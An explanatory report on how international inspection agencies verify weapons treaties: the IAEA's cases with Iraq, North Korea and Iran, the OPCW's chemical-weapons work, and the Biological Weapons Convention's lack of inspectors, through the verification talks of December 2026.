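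Iraq's success in hiding the programme was a failure of the kind of inspection that states had been willing to accept, not necessarily of international inspection in general. In Bradley and Kelley's terms, the agency had a narrow mandate and little independence. It found far more within months of getting wider powers and better intelligence, but few states will accept such powers unless they have just lost a war.

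The agency's board responded by confirming the agency's right to special inspections, which required no new treaty. Other powers needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples from surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to adopt it.

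In 1992, before the protocol existed, North Korea declared to the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so more than once, so it might have hidden a larger amount. They asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. Detecting the discrepancy was a considerable success for the agency, only two years after the embarrassment in Iraq.

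The response was weaker. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in early 2003 it withdrew from the NPT. The board reported it to the Security Council again, but the council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

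Iran's case has lasted longer. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA spent the next few years uncovering nuclear work that Iran had failed to declare, and in 2005 its board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in late 2006. The 2015 nuclear deal gave the agency more access than it had in any other country, and its reports showed that Iran was keeping to the main limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding those limits the next year. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

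On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, both aiming to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attacks and restricted its inspectors. The agency estimated that when Israel attacked, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. As 2026 began, inspectors still could not verify where all of it was, so the agency knew less about this uranium than it had before the attacks.

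Delegated inspection adds to national intelligence but does not replace it. In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, inspectors depended on outsiders to tell them where to look. The lead could come from a spy satellite or an exile group, and the inspectors' agency then had the access and expertise to test it.

### The OPCW and chemical weapons

The CWC gives its institution more to do than the NPT gives the IAEA. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors watch them do it. The inspectors also visit civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals. Bradley and Kelley call this a form of police-type authority because it allows outsiders onto a state's territory. An Executive Council of 41 governments supervises the work. A conference of all the parties sits above the council and can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote.

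Destroying the declared stockpiles is the OPCW's clearest achievement. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original deadline of 2007. Russia kept admitting the inspectors after it annexed Crimea in 2014, when its relations with the West were collapsing. The inspectors were only part of the reason the stockpiles were destroyed, because both countries wanted to get rid of ageing and dangerous weapons, and the United States helped to pay for Russia's destruction programme. But the inspectors gave each country reason to believe that the other was destroying its weapons as promised, and gave the rest of the world reason to believe that both were.

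The inspectors could count only what a state declared. For undeclared weapons, the treaty has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and the Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. In Koremenos and Raustiala's terms, this is a fire alarm, because a state must first make an accusation.

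No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that does so may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. The threat of an inspection could still deter cheating, but after nearly thirty years without a request, a violator might reasonably doubt that anyone will make one.

Syria was the hardest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them within a year, during a civil war. But the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Russia,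 which was protecting the Syrian government, accepted this limited mandate.

The Security Council added the missing power in 2015 by creating a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia then vetoed three attempts in less than a month to extend the team's mandate, and the team shut down in November 2017.

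In June 2018, Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto. The parties voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. That was 77% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds required. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. The majority relied on the conference's broad duty to ensure compliance, an example of how vague wording can help an institution expand its powers.

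By early 2023 the new investigators had attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time it had punished a member in this way. This was a very light penalty for gassing civilians. The findings also gave prosecutors a record and made it harder for other governments to pretend not to know. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and this achieved more in a few months than a decade of findings had, because the new government let inspectors visit places that Assad had never declared.

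### What delegation is worth

Delegation provides continuity, because an agency keeps its trained staff, laboratories and old samples when governments change or fall out. The OPCW's work on the American and Russian stockpiles continued through five American presidencies. Continuity is a better argument for delegation than the fact that the NPT and the CWC have outlasted the treaties between Washington and Moscow. Those two treaties also have far more members, so we can't tell what delegation contributed to their survival. Bradley and Kelley add that an agency builds up expertise no single member would have, and saves states from renegotiating every technical detail. Delegation can also make a promise more believable, since a state that admits inspectors gives itself less room to break its word.

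The other main benefit of delegation is neutral findings. When a former Russian spy was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples independently. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. Britain made that accusation itself, but it no longer had to persuade other governments that its scientists had identified the agent correctly.

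Neutral inspectors can also clear a state suspected of cheating. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own investigators afterwards reached much the same conclusion. The episode is good evidence that the agency could get a hard question right, but it gives little reason to think that powerful states will heed its findings.

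The main drawback of delegation is that states lose some control. Bradley and Kelley argue that this loss is particularly serious in security, because a state's survival may be at stake, and that it grows with the institution's independence. Russia accepted the CWC in the 1990s, and in 2018 other parties gave the treaty's inspectorate a new task over Russia's objections. Critics in the United States have long worried about a similar loss of control. Hathaway (2007) thinks they exaggerate the threat to sovereignty, since states choose to delegate. Her argument is persuasive when a state knew what it was agreeing to, but less so when an institution's powers grow later and leaving would have serious consequences.

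Powerful members can also capture an institution and bend it to their own purposes. In 2002 the United States accused the OPCW's first director general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and led a campaign to remove him. The parties dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have hindered a war. An international labour tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. Whatever the motive, his dismissal showed later directors that they could lose their jobs if they lost American support.

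Another danger is that a member state uses the inspectors to spy. In the 1990s a special UN commission looked for Iraq's remaining chemical and biological weapons and missiles. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq. This supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq resisted inspections out of concern for its security. It also shows that the transparency–security trade-off remains even when inspectors work for the UN.

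Delegation has changed punishment less than any other part of policing a treaty. Both the IAEA and the OPCW can refer a serious case to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friendly state. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained legally in force, but the council lost its own means of reporting violations.

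The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end Iran's sanctions relief but not to preserve it. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China, two powerful trading partners of Iran, refused to recognise the sanctions and had no intention of enforcing them.

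## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

The BWC has no inspectors because the governments that negotiated it doubted that inspections could work, and thought biological weapons were of so little use that no one would cheat. Most parties now want some form of verification, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block it, as the United States did in 2001.

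### What the treaty requires

Article I allows a party to hold any microbe or toxin for medicine, protection or other peaceful work, in amounts that suit the purpose, and bans holding it for any other reason. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. For example, a clinic may hold botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but a laboratory may not hold it to fill shells. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents for hostile purposes, in any quantity.

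Because the ban depends on purpose, it needs no list of forbidden microbes. It therefore covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out. But an inspector would have to find out why microbes were in a freezer, as well as what they were.

The other articles that matter most are:

- Article II, which gave parties nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Nobody had to watch them do it.
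- Article III, which forbids a party to pass such weapons to anyone or to help others make them.
- Article IV, which requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned work on its own territory.
- Article V, which requires parties to consult one another when a problem arises.
- Article VI, which lets a party complain to the UN Security Council and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the council starts.
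- Article VII, which obliges parties to help a country if the council decides that a breach has put it in danger.
- Article X, which gives parties a right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

A government deciding whether to let a company export a fermenter has to consider both Article III and Article X, and parties have argued for decades about how to balance the two.

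Article I doesn't mention using the weapons because an older treaty covered that. The parties settled any doubt in 1996 by agreeing that the BWC bans use too, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019).

### The Geneva Protocol and Nixon's decision

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not ban stockpiles, and it had other weaknesses. It bound its parties only towards one another, and many of them, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. For those states it was in effect a promise not to use germ weapons first, and any that planned to retaliate with such weapons needed to have them. Japan, which signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases during the Second World War. The United States ratified it only in 1975.

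By the 1960s the United States had a large germ weapons programme. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that it would give up these weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit itself to defensive research. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

Nixon's advisers had told him that germ weapons had little military use. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and might infect the side that releases them. American nuclear weapons also already deterred a germ attack. Germ weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a nuclear power had little to gain from showing poorer countries that germ weapons were worth having. Nixon also had political reasons to give them up. Thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in March 1968, after a nerve gas test, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism at home and abroad.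 He could answer some of this criticism by giving up germ weapons while keeping chemical ones.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows why a government that thought this way could do without inspectors. In the earlier example, the gain from having the weapon (W − V) was 6, and the treaty needed a 16% chance of detecting secret work in each period. If the weapon is nearly useless and the gain is only 1, one period of secret work brings an expected 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 and costs 0.1, so cheating is a losing choice even with no chance of detection. But the calculation depends on how much the other side values the weapon, and the Soviet Union turned out to value germ weapons far more than the United States did.

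### The British draft and what the superpowers removed

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons more than a year before Nixon's announcement. In August 1968 its representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, Fred Mulley, said that verification in the usual sense was impossible. According to UNIDIR, Britain believed a fully effective verification system was "beyond the wit of man to devise", but that a treaty could still include enough safeguards to make joining it an acceptable risk.

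The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They feared that banning only biological weapons would make poison gas look acceptable. Britain and the United States replied that armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones and would not give them up without inspections, which could take many years to negotiate. The Soviet Union gave way in March 1971. In return for postponing a chemical weapons ban, Article IX of the BWC commits parties to keep negotiating one, and they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) about twenty years later.

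This separation probably explains much of the difference between the two treaties. Governments made the effort to agree on inspectors for weapons they thought their enemies would want, but accepted a promise without inspections for weapons they thought nobody would want.

The British draft of 1969 had no inspectorate, but it had the UN Secretary-General investigate any alleged germ attack and report to the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union removed this role before they submitted identical drafts in August 1971. Under those drafts, complaints went straight to the council, where the two superpowers, Britain, France and China could veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. Only Articles IV to VII preserved any of the British safeguards, in weakened form. Besides doubting that inspections could work, the superpowers wanted to stay in control of any inquiry. Those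 doubts don't explain why they removed the Secretary-General's role, because investigating an actual outbreak is much easier than searching for a secret laboratory.

### Declarations in place of inspections

Sweden made an early attempt to strengthen the treaty at the parties' first review conference, in 1980. It proposed a committee that would establish the facts of a dispute before the Security Council took it up, but the conference agreed only that any party had the right to call a meeting of experts.

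In 1986, after a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union and American claims that toxins had been used in Asia, the parties agreed to exchange information every year. They called these declarations confidence-building measures and meant them as a stopgap. Many governments expected the CWC, then under negotiation, to soon provide a model for inspections.

The declarations are still the only regular exchange of information under the BWC. Their six forms ask about laboratories, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and relevant laws. No more than half the parties submitted them in any year up to 2018. Participation has since risen, with 106 submissions in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The 2025 total had reached a record 117 by 9 December, about 62% of the 189 parties.

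Nobody checks the declarations, so a higher return rate shows that more governments are willing to submit them, but not that they comply with the convention. Parties disagree about whether they have to take part, although the 1986 decision is politically binding. Bhutan told the other parties in August 2025 that small countries are mostly held back by a lack of staff rather than unwillingness. Shorter forms would help these countries but provide less information, while longer forms would probably reduce the number of returns.

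Some governments have gone further by voluntarily opening laboratories to outsiders. In 2016 Germany let 20 foreign experts into a military laboratory in Munich to judge whether its work was defensive, and in 2018 Georgia opened a laboratory in Tbilisi to visitors. Both groups of visitors were satisfied. These visits show that a sensitive laboratory can admit outsiders without serious harm. They are a much weaker test of compliance, because a government hiding weapons work would be unlikely to invite experts to the site where it was doing that work.

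### The protocol that failed in 2001

The most serious attempt to add inspectors began in 1991, when worries about Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons had made verification the most contentious subject among the treaty's parties. The parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including off-site ones, such as satellite images and reviews of scientific publications, and on-site ones, such as interviews, audits and sampling. They reported in September 1993 that no single measure could verify compliance but that some combinations could help.

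A year later the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol to the treaty. The draft protocol borrowed heavily from the CWC. The government would have had to declare the anthrax laboratory described at the start of this report if the site came under one of the protocol's categories, such as biodefence or high-containment work. International staff would have visited it routinely, without accusing anyone, to check that the declaration was accurate. A government that suspected weapons work could have requested a short-notice investigation of that laboratory or an undeclared one. A country that believed it had been attacked could have requested a separate investigation on its own territory.

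By 1999 the draft was 310 pages long and full of square brackets, which marked wording the negotiators had not agreed on. Several countries held practice inspections at their own laboratories and vaccine plants, but the governments that opposed visits still opposed them afterwards. In spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks collapsed.

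The American delegation argued first that methods designed for missiles and chemicals didn't suit biology. A government that was cheating could leave a secret laboratory out of its declaration, visitors to the declared sites would find nothing wrong, and everyone might feel safer than they were. Supporters of the protocol agreed that routine visits would rarely catch cheating. They expected the visits to make governments keep careful and honest records, which would make a missing laboratory easier to notice, and they relied on short-notice investigations for undeclared sites.

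The second American objection was that inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and of the biodefence programme. The draft included rules on confidentiality, and chemical companies were already undergoing inspections under the CWC. Drug companies face a different risk, though, because a company's most valuable secret may be a strain of bacteria, which an inspector could in principle grow from a swab.

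In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the American government had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to test whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant had made only harmless bacteria. Critics took the report as a sign of what Washington had wanted to hide from inspectors. But the experiment also supported the American case against inspections, because it suggested that a small plant could easily escape notice.

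The third objection concerned exports. The United States and its allies restrict sales of some biological equipment and microbes, and American officials thought the protocol would help countries such as Iran challenge those restrictions. Supporters answered that Tóth's text still let each government decide on its own exports. That was true, but Iran and others had made clear that they would keep opposing the restrictions.

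The United States was right that the protocol could not have reliably exposed a hidden weapons laboratory. Its case for having no inspectors at all was weaker, since it offered nothing comparable in their place. According to UNIDIR, several other governments had also resisted strong inspections and used the American rejection to put all the blame on Washington. Some delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus and had to stop.

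### Can anyone verify a ban on germ weapons?

People who think verification is impossible usually point first to the fact that germs reproduce. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the plutonium that enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall. But bacteria that divide every half hour can turn one cell into about a million in ten hours, so inspectors who check a laboratory's freezer learn little about how much it could have next month. A state could destroy its entire stock before the inspectors arrived and grow it again after they left. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists have concluded true verification may never be possible, both for this reason and because it is hard to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

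Supporters of inspections reply that inspectors can look for inconsistencies without having to count germs. The best example is Iraq after the Gulf War, where UN inspectors learned that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that amount. Iraqi officials could not account for much of it, and in July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. The inspectors needed four years, even with help from foreign intelligence and far greater powers than any government would accept voluntarily, but they verified a biological weapons breach by persistently checking paperwork.

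Much of the disagreement is about what verification has to achieve. If it has to establish with certainty that no laboratory is breaking the rules, the sceptics are right that it can't be done. In Coe and Vaynman's model, though, even a modest chance of detection can be enough to make cheating not worth the risk. CBW Events treats how much verification is enough as a decision for governments, and adds that doubling spending on it would not double anyone's confidence.

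The evidence suggests that inspectors with real powers would have a fair chance of finding a large state programme, which needs staff, supplies and places to test weapons. They would probably miss a small one. Governments have not jointly examined the technical side in depth since VEREX reported in 1993, so it is hard to be more definite. Sequencing a microbe's genes was slow and expensive then but is now routine, which could help inspectors trace a sample. Equipment has also become cheaper and smaller, which makes weapons work easier to hide.

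### The working group and the consensus rule

After 2001 the parties mostly avoided the subject of verification for two decades. In December 2022 their ninth review conference put it back on the agenda by setting up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has 60 days of talks over four years to cover seven topics, including verification, national laws and peaceful cooperation. The conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies, one to advise on new science and the other to organise help for poorer countries.

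The working group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. In 2018, CWC members voted to give that treaty's inspectors a new task over Russia's objections. In a BWC meeting, Russia could have blocked the decision.

A government can also block progress without openly rejecting anything. In December 2024 most parties wanted to call a special conference to set up the two new bodies early. Russia stopped this by arguing, nearly alone, that the group's instructions did not allow it. A year later the group spent five days trying to finish its report but got only to page 21 of a 29-page draft. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and CBW Events could not tell whether it was being thorough or stalling. Iran kept returning to amendments that nobody else had supported. The parties' annual meeting, planned for the following three days, ended after one day because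 Russia would not accept the agenda, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, worked within the consensus rule but left out any change to the draft that only one delegation wanted, telling the room that consensus was "not a veto". This speeds up drafting, but a delegation whose change is left out can still refuse the final report.

Governments keep the consensus rule because a decision that the major powers opposed would achieve little if they ignored it, and because small states like knowing that nobody can outvote them. The rule also lets the parties most likely to fear inspectors block the others from appointing any. The remaining parties could write a separate treaty, but it would not bind the states they most want to inspect.

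### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 the United States seemed to change its position. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant".

No plan followed the speech. In December 2025 the State Department sent Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary for arms control, to Geneva to explain the idea. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The American delegation did not submit a working paper.

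Software that searches scientific papers, purchases and shipping records could well help to find suspicious laboratories, but somebody would still have to visit them to learn which were doing weapons work, and the BWC has no inspectors to do that. Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories and five of them are doing weapons work. A program that caught all five and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would list about 105 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent.

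Trust is a further difficulty. CBW Events raises the question of whether a shared system could learn from secret national intelligence without leaking it, and whether governments would accept findings that nobody could explain. A government implicated by those findings would certainly ask for an explanation.

Fluegel agrees that AI can't close the gap by itself, but argues that diplomats should use the speech as a political opening. He thinks the United States might put more effort into the treaty if it could present the result as an export of American technology, for example by giving poorer countries AI tools for medical research and preparing their declarations.

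The United States has since taken mixed positions in the working group. In February 2026 it proposed that future talks on verification focus on the ban itself and the duty to destroy old weapons. That would be a sensible place to start, but many delegations objected that it was too narrow, and some of them want verification to cover the promises of peaceful cooperation too. In August the United States raised doubts about the words "legally-binding". Without a legally binding agreement, inspectors would have no right to enter a laboratory if its government refused.

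### Where the talks stand in December 2026

By the end of the working group's ninth session, held from 17 to 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, up from about 75% in February. Much of the increase came from informal talks between the two sessions. The figure slightly overstates the progress, because the remaining passages are the hardest and delegations may take back everything they have accepted if the whole report fails.

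The hardest dispute was about transfers. Countries that import biological equipment, with Iran among the most insistent, say sanctions and refused export licences break the promise in Article X. Exporting countries say they must be free to refuse a sale that might help someone make weapons, because Article III forbids such help. Both positions have a basis in the treaty, and the general purpose criterion doesn't settle the dispute, because an exporter has to guess what the buyer will do with a fermenter years from now.

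Meyer asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. They got agreement on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by basing it on what earlier review conferences had said, but part of it was still unsettled when the session ended. CBW Events reports that delegates also still disagreed over who may pay into a fund for poorer countries, after the United States objected to money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union.

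The working group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is supposed to set the dates of the tenth review conference in 2027. That conference would have to approve the group's recommendations, again by consensus.

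If the report fails, many governments may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder about moving the work to a different forum, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so the move would avoid the dispute over exports. But it covers only the use of germ weapons and would help little in finding a secret stockpile.

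Even if states adopted the draft in full, it would not create any inspectors. It would set up another working group, which would meet for perhaps 20 days a year to discuss what verification might involve. The estimated cost is about $600,000 a year, which is small for arms control but nearly a third of the BWC's current budget. Delegates have pointed out that a new organisation would be at least a decade away even if negotiations on a binding agreement began now.

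## What happens when a state breaks the Biological Weapons Convention?

A state that breaks the BWC risks exposure and diplomatic pressure, but nobody has ever used the treaty's own procedures to establish a breach or punish one. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history during the treaty's first seventeen years and faced no formal penalty. Iraq was punished very heavily, mainly because it had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Russia is the only state to have taken an accusation through every step the treaty offers, and only one other member of the Security Council sided with it.

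### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and became one of its three depositaries, but at about the same time it was expanding its germ weapons work. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine maker and did some of that work, but mainly developed weapons alongside the Ministry of Defence's laboratories. The whole programme may have employed 60,000 people at its peak, though this figure comes largely from former insiders. Many Soviet officials apparently never believed that Nixon had closed the American programme.

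In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. At least 66 died. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. Rumours reached the West through émigrés. According to UNIDIR, the United States raised the matter at the treaty's first review conference in March 1980, but only in its closing remarks, after the parties had agreed their final declaration. The two governments then discussed it privately. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the treaty, called these talks a "dialogue of the deaf".

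The United States could have complained to the Security Council but did not. UNIDIR thinks this was probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. The evidence was also disputed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on germ weapons, found the meat story plausible, and Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to defend it.

Scientists settled the question only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been when they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. His team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. Independent scientists had needed only a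 couple of visits, which suggests that an early investigation could also have found the truth.

The outbreak was evidence about one laboratory but revealed little about the size of the programme. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and provided much more information.

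Britain and the United States did not share Pasechnik's account with the convention's other parties. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately because they wanted his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms, and feared a scandal would weaken him. A joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, though its Soviet hosts denied this.

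Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, so he was better placed than most to know what had happened. Early in 1992 he admitted to American and British leaders that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and in May he told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. Russia also acknowledged the past programme in its annual BWC declaration.

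That September the three governments agreed to inspect one another. Teams could visit any non-military biological site at short notice, and would visit military sites once the governments had agreed on rules for them. Three rounds of visits took place, including Russian visits to American and British sites. The governments never agreed on the rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors, so nobody outside the country has been able to confirm that the programme ended.

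Russia faced no sanctions for any of this. The United States paid to secure or dismantle former Soviet weapons laboratories and to give their scientists civilian work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. This was probably wise, but another government considering cheating would have seen that the largest breach in the treaty's history had gone almost unpunished. The same American programme went on to support laboratories in Ukraine, and Russia later accused them of making weapons.

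### Iraq and the inspectors

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, as the Gulf War ceasefire required. Before the war, when it had only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Hiding the programme after June 1991 was a clearer breach, both of the BWC and of Security Council Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The resolution also created a special commission of inspectors and kept trade sanctions in place until Iraq complied.

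Iraq first declared that it had no biological weapons programme, then admitted to some defensive research. It passed off its main production plant as an animal-feed factory, and inspectors who visited could not prove that it was anything else. Their investigation of Iraq's imports forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had made biological agents for weapons, though it still denied having filled any weapons with them.

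The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the man who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Iraq blamed him for the deception, led inspectors to a large collection of documents on his chicken farm, and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. The inspectors had extracted the main admission a month earlier, but Kamel's flight revealed how far the work had gone. Coe and Vaynman write that outsiders discovered the hidden parts of the programme only after this chance defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit.

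Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. Later investigations supported his account, but Iraq had destroyed them secretly and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove that nothing was left.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam's fear of espionage. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also responsible for protecting him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

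The best evidence for this explanation is a set of captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had little reason to pretend in a private meeting. But American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. By 2002, US intelligence agencies believed Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, but almost entirely on presumption. They reasoned that a country so good at hiding things might leave no evidence.

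Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. This is much less certain. American officials had said in the 1990s that they would not support lifting sanctions even if Iraq disarmed, which gave Saddam little reason to cooperate. When inspectors returned in late 2002, Iraq let them into a presidential palace, but the United States still invaded a few months later. According to the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so a clean inspection would have offered only temporary reassurance.

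### Russia's complaint against the United States and Ukraine

Under Article V, a party that suspects a violation can call a formal meeting of all the parties. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading an insect pest that had damaged Cuba's potato crop. UNIDIR reports that both countries and many other delegations were satisfied with how the meeting went, although it did not settle the accusation. Cuba did not pursue the matter further.

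Russia used the procedure next. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed the United States had been funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties met in Geneva that September to hear the complaint, and Russia presented documents and a list of questions. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on human and animal health, and that American support had begun as a way to secure dangerous microbes left over from Soviet times. The meeting ended without consensus.

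On 24 October Russia became the first state to file a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all 15 council members investigate and report by the end of November. When the council voted on 2 November, only China joined Russia in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto.

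Russia's documents showed that the laboratories had received American money and handled dangerous microbes. A public health laboratory has to handle the microbes that cause disease in its region, and Article I of the BWC allows it to. Russia needed evidence of a hostile purpose, but produced none that convinced most other governments. UN officials told the council that they knew of no biological weapons programme but had no mandate or capacity to investigate. Inspectors might have cleared the two accused governments, as the IAEA had tried to clear Iraq in 2003.

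The accusation has therefore persisted. On 12 June 2026 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material that her office described as evidence of long-standing American funding for over 120 laboratories in more than 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. A week later Russia's Defence Ministry called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the treaty, as Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports. The Irish fact-checker Raymond (2026) rejected Gabbard's claims in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. The funding had been public for years, and neither it nor a list of microbes is evidence of weapons work.

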